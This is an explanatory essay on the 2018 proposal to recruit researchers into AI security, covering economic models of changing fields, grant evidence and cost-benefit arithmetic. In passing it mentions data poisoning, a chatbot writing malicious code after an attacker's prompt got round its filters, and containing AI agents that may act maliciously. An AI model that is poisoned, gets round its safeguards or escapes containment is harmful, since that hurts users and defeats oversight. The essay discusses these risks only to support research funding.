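# Recruiting expert researchers to AI security: awareness-raising, research agendas and funding

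## The 2018 proposal to recruit experts to AI security

AI security is the study of how to protect artificial intelligence (AI) systems from attack and prevent or limit their malicious use. It draws on machine learning, computer security and public policy, but in 2018 most of the people who could have contributed were working on other subjects. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to survey the whole field in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They ended their research proposals by writing that it would be necessary to "incentivize individuals and organizations with the relevant expertise" to pursue this research.

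The 2018 proposal began with the report itself, which would raise awareness of the problems and lay out a first research agenda, a published list of questions for other researchers to take up. The next step was to get commitment from people and organisations with relevant expertise and a proven track record. The last was extra public and private funding, which would "also help to seed interest and recruit attention" in the relevant research communities. This order was probably not intended as a strict timetable, since funding meant to seed interest has to arrive before the interest does, and a senior researcher may want to see a grant before committing to anything.

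The passage closes the fourth of the report's priority research areas, which covers privacy protection, defensive uses of AI, the monitoring of resources such as hardware and talent, and changes to the law. It begins "For all of the above", which could mean only those topics or all four areas, including red teaming (staged attacks on one's own systems) and secure hardware. The wider reading fits better, since chip designers need a reason to take up AI security as much as lawyers do. The passage is only four sentences long and leaves the proposal untested, with no evidence that awareness, agendas, commitment or money would bring anyone in. That is reasonable, since Brundage and colleagues called their report exploratory.

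### The workshop, the authors and the threats

The proposal grew out of a workshop on "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017 by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin chaired it. According to *Bad actors and AI*, a short notice about the event from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the organisers invited specialists in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. The first day consisted of talks and group discussions of threats and defences. On the second day, a smaller group agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable.

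Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft, based largely on notes from the discussions, and sent it to the participants and some other experts. The finished report ran to 100 pages and, according to Cussins (2018) in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, had 26 authors from 14 institutions. Besides the university centres, the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement named the AI company OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group) and the Center for a New American Security (a think tank). One author, Helen Toner, worked at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had paid part of the cost. The group asking for private funding therefore already included funders. Researchers who had not taken part were a harder audience, and a separate recommendation called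 for outreach to "as-yet unengaged AI and cybersecurity researchers".

Brundage and colleagues sorted the threats into three domains. Digital security concerns computer systems and the people who use them. For example, AI can automate spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a message to one victim, and attackers can poison the data from which an AI system learns. Physical security concerns attacks with or through machines, such as a swarm of small drones or a hacker making a driverless car crash. Political security concerns protecting privacy and truthful public debate from mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and doctored video. The group considered only deliberate harm, and only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years.

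No single profession covers that range. An engineer who can stop data poisoning may know nothing about propaganda, so "relevant expertise" refers to different people in different parts of the proposal.

### Security, safety and the vocabulary of recruitment

The definition of AI security has changed since 2018. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field expanded from adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs and data that fool a model, to the wider overlap between AI and cybersecurity. It covers the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), whether models make cyberattacks easier, and the containment of AI agents that may act maliciously. It mostly leaves out automated propaganda, which was a large part of the 2018 survey. The UK government used another definition in February 2025, when it renamed its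 AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime as examples of the new focus. Any count of AI security researchers depends on which definition is used, and the broad 2018 definition is the right one for judging the 2018 proposal.

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm through their own behaviour. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish it from AI security by intent. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message. If she worries that noise on the line will garble it, she can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which Bob can recompute to detect changes. An enemy who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum too, so Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key. In AI, a chatbot that gives false medical advice because of gaps in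 its training data is a safety problem, while one that writes malicious code because an attacker's prompt got round its filters is a security problem.

The two fields still overlap. A hacker who takes over a driverless car and crashes it causes a safety failure through a security breach. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* classifies malicious use under safety.

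*AI Security Priorities* is a research agenda. Gekker and colleagues asked experts which problems mattered most and where work would achieve the most, ranked the answers, and wrote up the result partly for people who want to enter the field. A funder can steer researchers towards a topic by issuing a targeted call, which invites applications for money set aside for that topic. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs its programmes this way. Brundage and colleagues mention one of them, Assured Autonomy, which sought ways to guarantee the safety of systems that keep learning while in use. In an open call, the applicant picks the topic, as when a national research council invites computer scientists to propose any project they like.

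A track record is past work that is evidence a person or organisation can do the new work. A cryptographer whose protocols have withstood years of attack has a track record in security, though perhaps not in AI. Additionality is the part of the funded work that would not have happened without the funding. If a foundation pays for ten papers on data poisoning, and the researchers would have written seven of them anyway on other grants, the additionality is three papers, regardless of the quality of the ten.

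### Established experts and newcomers

The passage gives no reason for requiring a proven track record, but other parts of the 2018 report suggest some. Brundage and colleagues describe two occasions when leading scientists helped their own field face its dangers. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra played a key role in a 1968 NATO conference at Garmisch that built agreement on the growing risks from software. The biochemist Paul Berg played a similar role in a 1975 conference at Asilomar on recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different sources. That conference promoted a moratorium on some experiments and started research on containment. Both examples were chosen with their success already known, and the scientists contributed largely by using their authority to get colleagues to agree that a problem existed. The examples don't show whether such people will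 then spend years working on the problem themselves.

Workshop participants feared that technical researchers would avoid working on malicious use because the association might tarnish AI's reputation and lead to funding cuts or premature regulation. A respected researcher who takes up the subject can ease that worry by making it safer for others to follow. Past work is also one of the few things a funder can judge by in any new subject, since the proposed work has not been done yet.

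But in 2018 hardly anyone could have had a track record of studying the malicious use of AI, since, according to the proposal itself, nobody had yet analysed the subject comprehensively. The experts would have to come from neighbouring fields, and they would lose time, skill and standing by changing subject.

There is some evidence that newcomers of this sort do well. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined what happened to fields of life science after an eminent researcher died prematurely. The researcher's collaborators published less in the field, while everyone else published more, by 8.6% on average in the working-paper version. The additional papers drew on a different body of earlier work, were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and came more often from scientists who had not been active in the field before.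 Citations measure attention more than truth, and a researcher's death is very different from a recruitment drive. Still, the result suggests that outsiders can contribute valuable ideas from elsewhere, and that established leaders can deter them. AI security was a young field in 2018, with few established leaders who could do so.

People who are new to research altogether may be less attached to a field's prevailing assumptions, but they have had little time to master what it already knows, a problem called the "burden of knowledge". *Beginner's Charm* (2025) favors beginners. In its data, teams with a larger share of authors who had never published before tended to write more "disruptive" papers, meaning papers that later authors cite without also citing the older work behind them.

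That measure is disputed. An earlier study of 64,385 scientists with careers of 40 years or more found that highly disruptive papers become rarer with career age. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues in response that the data show only that younger researchers tend to cite differently from senior ones. The objection also applies to *Beginner's Charm*, and is serious enough that disruption scores should not decide whom to recruit. Regardless of their scores, beginners have the advantage of having no earlier subject to leave.

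### Awareness, effort and better answers

Recruitment can succeed in three easily confused ways. It can make more people aware of a problem, get more people to work on it, or lead to better answers.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), the report of an expert workshop, describes adversarial machine learning as a fast-growing field that by some counts still made up less than 1% of academic AI research, and that the wider research community knew little about. Much of the work was on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model err. These may not resemble what real attackers would do. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues had listed adversarial examples among the hard problems that academics already had good reason to tackle, and researchers did turn to them. The case for incentives is stronger for less glamorous questions that academic careers do not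 reward.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that progress has been slow despite a decade of considerable work, even on simplified "toy" problems such as making an image classifier withstand tiny changes to its input. They also argue that lax evaluation has often held the field back. Others disagree and point to newer models that are demonstrably harder to attack than their predecessors. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true in the average case but see hardly any improvement in the worst case.

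The number of people working on AI safety is hard to estimate, and even counts of papers differ widely. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts accepted papers at the three main machine learning conferences, using a language model to sort them by title and abstract. It lists 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come, a rise from 0.3% to 8.3% of all accepted papers. About a quarter of the safety papers in the whole period concern adversarial robustness or red teaming, which many people would call security. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page covers English-language articles more generally and lists 11,829 with a US author for 2019 to 2024, about twenty times the conference count's worldwide total for the same years. Over that period, the number of articles with a US author grew 66%, while the number of safety papers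 at the conferences rose fortyfold.

Neither count shows why anyone moved. For 2026, the conference tally links only 150 of the 954 safety papers with retrievable text to a safety organisation or funder on its list, so most of the growth came from elsewhere. Funding may still have mattered alongside awareness, because the list is incomplete and a funder may have drawn in the first few people, whom the rest then followed. However, some of the 150 papers would surely have appeared without help. The steepest rise, from 101 papers in 2023 to 370 in 2024, came soon after ChatGPT made language models famous, which was not the result of any research agenda or grant programme.

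The 2018 proposal is best read as several claims that could be true or false independently. An awareness campaign might make a problem famous without recruiting anyone. A grant might recruit people who produce nothing useful, or pay for good answers that were coming anyway. Evaluating each method therefore means finding out whether it draws attention to a problem, recruits researchers or produces useful work. This requires some idea of what the same researchers would otherwise have done, which could come from comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one.

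## Why a researcher would change subject: the theory

Suppose that a cryptographer is deciding whether to take up AI security. A simple model treats her decision as a sum. She moves if

R_new + v + pB − c > R_old

R_old is the career reward she expects from staying in her present subject, including pay, promotion, reputation and job security. R_new is the career reward she expects in AI security, and v is the value she puts on solving the new problem for its own sake. She has a probability p of winning an award worth B, so pB is the award's expected value. The switching cost, c, is what she loses in time, skill, equipment and reputation by moving.

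The methods proposed in 2018 change different terms in the sum. Awareness raises v, since nobody can care about a problem they have never heard of. An agenda lowers c if it lists problems close to her existing skills. It also raises R_new if it draws other people into the field, because more colleagues can then review, cite and hire her. Money raises pB by funding more awards or larger ones.

### A worked example

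The figures below are illustrative, in arbitrary units. R_old is 10 throughout, so the cryptographer moves only if the total is above 10. Except where the table gives another figure, the award is worth 12 and she has a one-in-five chance of getting it, so pB is 2.4.

| Situation | R_new | v | pB | c | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a grant only | 5 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 | 3.4 | stays |
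| Grant chance and awareness | 5 | 2 | 2.4 | 4 | 5.4 | stays |
| Grant chance and an agenda that others take up | 9 | 0 | 2.4 | 2 | 9.4 | stays |
| Awareness and agenda, no grant | 9 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 9 | stays |
| All three | 9 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 | 11.4 | moves |
| A certain award only | 5 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 13 | moves |

The agenda contributes most here, adding 6 points to the total, but 4 of those depend on other people entering. If they ignore the agenda, R_new stays at 5, the total with all three methods is 7.4, and she stays where she is. Her colleagues face the same problem. Each might be glad to move if others did, but all of them may stay because nobody wants to go first. This is another reason to seek commitments from people with a track record, because when a respected researcher moves publicly, the others have reason to expect that they won't be moving alone.

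A guaranteed award recruits her without awareness-raising or an agenda, but only while it lasts. When it ends, she compares the 5 she can expect in AI security with the 10 in her old subject, and goes back. With all three methods in place, she compares 11 (R_new plus v) with 10 and stays, since she has already incurred the switching cost.

This example probably makes going back look too easy. Returning also has a switching cost, and if that cost were 6, returning would be worth 4 to her and staying 5, so she would stay in AI security even without an agenda. She would also have gained skills and a reputation there during the grant. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, reports that scientists drawn into new topics by targeted grants tended to stay, which counts against the example's prediction that a researcher drawn by money alone would go back.

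The model also assumes that she changes subject before she knows whether she has won the grant. This is realistic for someone who needs months of preliminary results to apply, but other researchers can apply first and move only if they win. With neither awareness nor an agenda, winning would leave the cryptographer 3 points better off than staying (13 against 10), so a one-in-five chance of winning is worth 0.6 points to her. She will apply only if that outweighs the effort of writing the proposal. With both, winning would bring her total to 21, so the same chance is worth 2.2 points. A long application form can therefore put off the people a funder most needs to persuade.

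### Career rewards and the company of others

Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994) why science gives most credit to whoever publishes a result first. An employer can't easily observe how well a researcher is thinking, but other researchers can check a finished result, so it makes sense to reward results. Crediting whoever publishes first also encourages researchers to disclose what they have found. A teaching salary protects unlucky researchers, who would earn nothing if they were paid only for results.

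R_new therefore depends on having colleagues who can recognise a good result, and a new subject has few of them. Secrecy lowers R_new further. A researcher who discovers how to make a widely used model help with a cyberattack may have to withhold the details and so lose some of the credit.

Competition for credit can also push people towards neglected work. Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) shows how, using a model of a community that can attack a problem by more than one method. Suppose, for illustration, that ten researchers can choose between a method with a 60% chance of success and another with a 30% chance, however many people use each. If they all choose the likelier method, the community has a 60% chance of solving the problem, and each researcher has a 6% chance of the credit. The first to switch would have a 30% chance of the credit, because no one else would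 share it. People will keep switching until about seven use the likelier method and three use the other, because nobody then gains by changing. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the community's chance of solving the problem is then 72%.

Michael Strevens extended this argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Society gains little when a second team makes the same discovery, so a rule that gives the first team all the credit can spread researchers across projects better than one that also rewards later teams.

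In Kitcher's example each new arrival reduces everyone else's share of the credit, whereas in the cryptographer's case new arrivals raise R_new from 5 to 9. Both effects are real, since the first few dozen people in a subject create its conferences, reviewers and jobs, and later arrivals increasingly compete for them. In a comment that Myers cites, the economist Samuel Kortum similarly asked how large the deterrent effect of competition is compared with the benefit of learning from more scientists. In a young field, new arrivals make a research agenda more attractive to others, but the same agenda might attract nobody to a crowded field.

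In Kitcher's model, researchers also know that a solution will bring them credit. Daron Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011) covers subjects where a solution may bring them none. In Myers's account of the model, a scientist divides her effort between a technology that already brings rewards and one that may do so later. If someone else has overtaken her work by then, she gets nothing for having started early, although society still benefits because the later scientist builds on what she did.

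The effect can be large. Suppose that the unrewarded technology has an even chance of becoming the rewarded one, that the chance of success rises with the square root of effort, and that each success improves a technology by 20%. If nobody can overtake her, the scientist puts 10% of her effort into the unrewarded technology, which is also the best share for society. If there is an even chance that somebody will overtake her, she puts in about 4%, while the best share for society rises to about 11%. The numbers are illustrative, but the direction of both changes is Acemoglu's result. AI security in 2018 looked much like the unrewarded technology, since many of the attacks that Brundage and colleagues described had not happened yet.

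The same model implies that some difficulty in changing subject is useful. People who can't easily leave an unfashionable subject preserve expertise in it, which becomes valuable if demand shifts. A funder who made it effortless for everyone to follow the latest topic would lose that reserve of expertise.

### The value of the problem and the pull of money

The term v matters only if researchers care about more than pay. Scott Stern tested whether they do in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He compared job offers made to the same biologist and found that those with more room for science tended to carry lower pay. Comparing the salaries of different people could hide this trade-off, because abler scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom.

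His model shows why both sides accept this. Suppose a scientist's ordinary work is worth 100 to a firm. She values the freedom to do science at 30, and her share of the extra revenue from her science would be 10. The firm offers her 100 for a job without that freedom, or 80, including the 10, for a job with it. She takes the second job because the pay and the freedom together are worth 110 to her.

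Scientists will give up money for work they value, so a campaign that raises v can save a funder money when recruiting for AI security. But they give up some of that money for the freedom to choose their own problems, which a targeted call restricts. A researcher who would move for a modest open grant might want a larger one if the funder picks the question. Stern's subjects were also choosing between jobs within their own field, not deciding whether to leave it.

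Larger awards attract more rivals, so pB grows more slowly than B. If a funder doubles the award from 12 to 24 and the extra applicants cut the cryptographer's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.12, pB rises only from 2.4 to 2.88. Myers allows for this when he estimates how scientists respond to targeted calls from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US funder of medical research. In his model, a scientist's chance of applying depends on how close the call is to her past work, how much money it offers and how many rivals she expects. Leaving out the rivals makes scientists look much less responsive to money than they are, but he finds very large switching costs even when they are included.

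### Why anyone should pay

The model so far explains how a funder could recruit the cryptographer, but not why a government or charity should, when AI companies have plenty of money and their own systems to protect. The usual answer is that AI security research is a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others and that its producer can't easily withhold it from people who haven't paid.

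The argument begins with the premise that much of the benefit of research goes to people other than those who pay for it. This is plausible for published research, because once somebody has published a good way to detect poisoned training data, every developer can use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* notes that economists have been estimating the returns to research since the 1950s, and have documented knowledge spilling over between firms, industries and countries. In a study of NIH funding that Myers summarises, an extra $10 million led to 2.3 more industry patents, and half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. Medicine relies on patents more than AI security does, so the figures don't carry over, but there is little reason to expect AI security knowledge to spread less.

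The next premise is that private funders will spend less than the research is worth because they get only part of the benefit. The objection about companies is strongest here. A developer whose model weights are stolen loses an asset that was very expensive to make, and Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) warns that rushing untrustworthy models to market will scare customers away. But the same article gives governments the job of ensuring that companies have the right financial incentives.

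Whether companies have enough reason to fund security research depends on who bears the loss from an attack. Suppose an attack would do $10 million of damage and $3 million of research would prevent it. If the developer bears the whole loss, it will pay for the research and needs no subsidy. If the developer loses $2 million and the public loses $8 million, the research is still worth doing, but the developer will not pay for it.

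*Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), a submission to the US government from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), gives examples from different points on this scale. It grants that leading AI companies have some incentive to prevent misuse, but argues that the risk to the public could be far greater than that incentive. Chipmakers have strong commercial reasons to make their chips faster, but much weaker ones to make them hard to smuggle. Smuggling harms the country by undermining export controls, but the chipmaker has already made its sale.

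The argument is weakest for stolen weights, because the developer bears so much of the loss. Yet according to IFP, no AI training data centre in 2025 could withstand even routine attacks by the most capable hackers. Developers may have been ignoring the part of the loss that would fall on the country, but it is equally possible that such protection is difficult and takes years to build, in which case the companies' incentives were not the problem.

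Matheny argued in testimony to Congress that a major AI accident could cause the United States to lose its lead in the technology, much as nuclear accidents set back the acceptance of nuclear power. Such an accident would hurt every developer, but each has an incentive to let the others pay for preventing it.

Some commentators infer underinvestment from the gap between public and private spending. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 financial year, against more than $109 billion of private investment in AI in 2024. An article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, takes a similar gap as a sign that the US spends too little on basic research. The gap is weak evidence of underinvestment, because the private total includes much besides research and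 neither total shows how much goes to security.

If companies do spend too little, insurance could be an alternative to a subsidy. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same for the most severe AI risks. If developers then had to carry insurance at those prices, harm to outsiders would become a cost to them, so they would have a reason to pay for research that reduced it. This would help less with research that everybody can copy, since each developer would still prefer a rival to pay for it.

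The argument also depends on public money adding to private spending rather than replacing it. If a government pays for work that a company was about to fund, the company can keep its money. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) says that NIH spending increased patenting without crowding out private investment. The study that Myers summarises finds that NIH funding even increased firms' own research spending. But drug companies use NIH discoveries to develop products they can sell, whereas a government that funds research on securing models may be paying for work that the developers would otherwise have had to do themselves.

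Finally, there have to be researchers who can do the work. If switching costs keep most of them in their current fields, a sudden increase in funding will mainly raise the pay of those already in AI security.

### Whether the benefits would cover the cost

A public good can still cost more than it is worth, and nobody can say with confidence how much harm a programme of AI security research would prevent. Break-even analysis instead calculates how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost, so that readers can judge whether a benefit of that size is plausible.

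In March 2026 RAND, a US research institute, published a break-even analysis of a proposed $10 billion national programme of AI research. Society Speaks' *Vérification des faits concernant un investissement majeur national en recherche et développement* (2026), a page for public debate, says that the research would be on AI trustworthiness and that the analysis examined whether a major national investment could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. Such an analysis can show under which assumptions the spending would pay for itself, but not whether those assumptions are true.

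Whether a $10 billion programme would pay for itself depends on how much damage AI incidents would otherwise cause. As a rough calculation that ignores discounting, if incidents would cost the United States $20 billion a year for ten years, or $200 billion in all, the programme would break even by preventing 5% of the damage. If they would cost only $2 billion a year, it would have to prevent half. Below $1 billion a year, it could not pay for itself even by preventing every incident, unless it also reduced the risk of rare disasters. Cutting the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point would be enough to break even.

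RAND had applied similar reasoning in an October 2025 report on when preventing, limiting or responding to AI risks is worth the cost. According to *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), that report drew on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to describe AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. Because that range is so wide, a programme's value depends heavily on how often the expensive incidents happen.

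The calculation gives much larger sums if it includes a risk to human survival. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* starts from the $10 million at which US policymakers roughly value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that sum could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending worked. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no value placed on future generations. One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year, thirty times the entire cost of the proposed programme. But AI security covers only part of AI's existential risk, and the result depends on research being able to reduce that risk.

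All of these calculations assume that none of the funded work would have happened anyway. If 70% of it would have, and all of it is equally useful, the funded research in the $200 billion example would have to prevent about 17% of the damage, rather than 5%, for the programme to break even.

Recruits also leave other work behind. The cryptographer might otherwise have spent the same years making bank payments harder to forge. In deciding whether to move, she weighs her own losses but not those of the banks' customers, so a funder has to count theirs separately.

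## Studies of researchers who changed subject

In the simple decision model, switching costs can keep a researcher in her old subject even when she would like to work on the new one. Several groups have tried to measure those costs and find out whether grants and prizes overcome them. Their data cover science as a whole, or mainly medicine and energy research, so the results need some adjustment to apply to AI security.

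AI security should be cheaper to enter than a new topic in medicine, because someone who wants to attack language models mainly needs computing time and access to the models, whereas a medical researcher who changes topic may need new instruments, animals and ethical approvals. But a machine learning researcher can often leave for a company that pays far more than a university, so a grant that would attract a biologist might not be enough. A lawyer who takes up AI policy needs no laboratory but may have to learn a great deal about the technology.

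### How well researchers do after moving

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the journals that researchers cite to measure how far they move from their earlier work. Pivot size is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the journals that a new paper cites and those that its author cited before. It is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the earlier work, and 1 if it cites none of the same journals.

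Suppose the cryptographer's earlier work cites a cryptography journal three times, a computer security journal once and a machine learning journal never, which gives the list (3, 1, 0). Her first paper on AI security gives (0, 1, 3). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 1. Each list has length √(3² + 1²) = √10, so the product of their lengths is 10. Dividing 1 by 10 gives a similarity of 0.1, and the pivot size is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

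Hill and colleagues applied this measure to 25.8 million papers and looked at how often they were later cited. Among the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were in the most cited 5% of their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest pivots. This "pivot penalty" appeared across fields and career stages, among more and less productive researchers, and under different funding and collaboration arrangements. It has also grown over the decades.

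The move can still be worthwhile despite a penalty of that size. At those rates, a researcher who moves as far as possible will write about three high-impact papers for every ten she would have written by staying. If a high-impact paper on AI security is worth four times as much to the public as one in her old subject, the public still gains. But she loses, because employers reward her for citations rather than public benefit, so a funder would have to compensate her.

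People may change subject because their old work was going badly, in which case their later papers might have done poorly anyway. The COVID-19 pandemic is a useful test of this, since it drew researchers in for reasons that had little to do with how their careers were going. In the survey behind *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers' career prospects*, 23.2% of respondents said they had changed their focus to pandemic-related research. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* describes authors arriving from remote topics, some of them well outside the main subject of their careers. Hill and colleagues found a substantial pivot penalty for COVID-19 research too. An emergency can evidently recruit many researchers quickly, but it doesn't give them the skills of those already in the field.

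How a funder should respond to the penalty for changing subject depends on its cause. If a newcomer's work is as good as before but goes unread because nobody in the new field knows her, introductions and publicity would help. If the work is worse because she lacks expertise, she needs training and time. Two results from Hill and colleagues point towards expertise. The penalty appears at every career stage, including among people with little reputation to lose, and papers with large pivots draw less on well-established combinations of earlier work. Neither result rules out reputation as a cause, since an experienced researcher may have both problems.

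Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied doctoral applicants, who did not yet have much expertise or reputation to leave behind. They analysed 171,347 applications to a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to enter a different subject from their last degree. These applicants had slightly lower grades on average. After allowing for grades, test scores and background, an average-sized change of subject was associated with a 0.8 percentage point lower chance of admission, against an overall admission rate of 15%. This penalty is small, about the same as that for an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower.

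Admitted students who had changed subject took longer to finish. At any given time, a student who had made an average-sized change was about 11% less likely to graduate than one who had made none. But Xiang and colleagues found no clear difference in how many papers the two groups published early on or in how often others cited them. The students who had changed subject were also no more likely to produce exceptional work, so the study doesn't support the idea that outsiders take bigger risks for bigger rewards. The results might have been worse if the university had admitted everyone, because it had already turned away the applicants it trusted least. Still, changing subject at the beginning of a career looks much less damaging than changing later.

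Xiang and colleagues also noticed that a reference from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the admission penalty. The effect was statistically significant with two of their measures of distance, but not with the one they relied on most. If the effect is real, a few months of work with an established researcher could be an inexpensive way to help people into AI security, because newcomers would learn something and gain a referee whom their next employer trusts.

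The pivot size of a move into AI security is hard to estimate. Much of the technical work appears at the same few conferences as other machine learning research. Suppose 90% of a researcher's citations used to go to those conferences and 10% to security journals, and the split becomes 80% and 20% after she takes up data poisoning. She now works on a different problem, but if the measure treats conferences like journals, her pivot size is only about 0.01, whereas the cryptographer's was 0.9. Recruits to the same subject can therefore face very different penalties, and the average penalty across all of science is a poor guide for either researcher.

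### The price of a change of direction

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examines how much money it takes to get scientists to change subject. The NIH mostly funds medical projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also issues targeted calls, each setting aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared each call with the earlier publications of the scientists who might have applied, which produced 20.2 million scientist-call pairs. Only about one pair in 1,800 led to an application.

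He measured how far each scientist would have had to move using the method that PubMed, a database of medical papers, uses to suggest related articles. It treats two texts as similar if they share many terms, and gives rare terms more weight than common ones. He then estimated how the chance of applying rose with the similarity between the call and the scientist's past work, and with the money on offer. Comparing the two estimates shows how much it costs to move a scientist a given distance. If making a call slightly less similar to scientists' past work puts off as many people as an extra million dollars attracts, then moving a scientist that far costs a million dollars.

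Similarity mattered far more than money. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. In one version of the model in the online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science*, a typical difference in similarity (one standard deviation) changed the chance of applying about four times as much as a typical difference in the size of the fund. The ratio is nearly seven if the model leaves out the rivals whom a larger fund attracts.

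The central estimate is that a scientist would need to expect four times as much funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to her past work. One standard deviation is a surprisingly small change. The appendix gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A project close to that would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same animals, and an average next project would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. The difference between those two projects is roughly one standard deviation. A cryptographer who starts work on language models is making a much larger change.

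The dollar figures vary between versions of the study. The abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave a figure of an extra $1 million a year for a change of one standard deviation. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) wrote that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change her work by 30%, which he called a common amount of change. The published abstract says only that even a small change requires "a substantial amount of funding in expectation".

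The two sums are compatible. The average award in the appendix paid about $400,000 in its first year and $1.9 million in total, nearly five times as much, and an extra $1 million a year for four or five years comes to $4–5 million. But the sums may not describe the same amount of change, and awards have grown since then, so the fourfold ratio is safer to apply to another field.

A funder can also raise a researcher's expected funding by improving the odds of winning. In Myers's data, about 47% of applications to targeted calls were successful. Guaranteeing the money to a chosen researcher would therefore slightly more than double her expected funding without increasing the award. This only helps a funder who knows whom to choose, but it would also spare unsuccessful applicants the work of applying.

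The price may be lower in AI security, for three reasons. Single pieces of biomedical equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, a barrier that much AI research doesn't have. Most of the applications also date from the early 2000s, before language models made it easier to learn an unfamiliar subject. And some of the reluctance that Myers measured may have been dislike of the topics. NIH staff told him that they designed calls to fill gaps in the agency's funding, and the director of its mental health institute said that one purpose of the calls was to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". Scientists might avoid a neglected field even if it were close to their own. AI security was that kind of field in 2018, but it is less so now that the subject is in the news.

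Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra expense. But about 20% of applications to the targeted calls came from people the NIH classed as new investigators, compared with 26% in the open competitions. An ordinary targeted call therefore seems to suit a funder who wants people with a track record, as in the 2018 proposal, better than one who wants beginners.

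### Whether the money or the call moves people

Myers also tested whether scientists who win a grant then do anything different. At the NIH, panels judge the quality of proposals, but separate institutes, each with its own budget, pay for them. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances of funding if one goes to an institute with more money to spare. Myers compared scientists with such proposals, which separates the effect of the grant from the effect of being a better scientist. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years.

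Results from energy research are more encouraging. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared the publications of scientists funded by the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF) with those of similar scientists. After funding, the grant holders' work moved closer to the grant's topic than the comparison group's did. Scientists funded by ARPA-E, an energy research agency modelled on DARPA, shifted most. ARPA-E explicitly tries to attract scientists who are new to clean energy. Scientists funded through general NSF calls shifted less.

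This is the best evidence that a public agency can recruit outsiders if it sets out to, and ARPA-E is closer than the NIH to what a funder of AI security might set up. But part of the contrast may be arithmetical, because a newcomer has more room to move towards the grant topic than someone whose work already matches it. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, a scientist who starts at 0.8 can rise by at most 0.2, but one who starts at 0.2 can rise by 0.5 and still be further from the topic than the first. An agency that selects newcomers will therefore tend to record larger shifts, even if its grants are no better than other agencies' at changing what researchers study.

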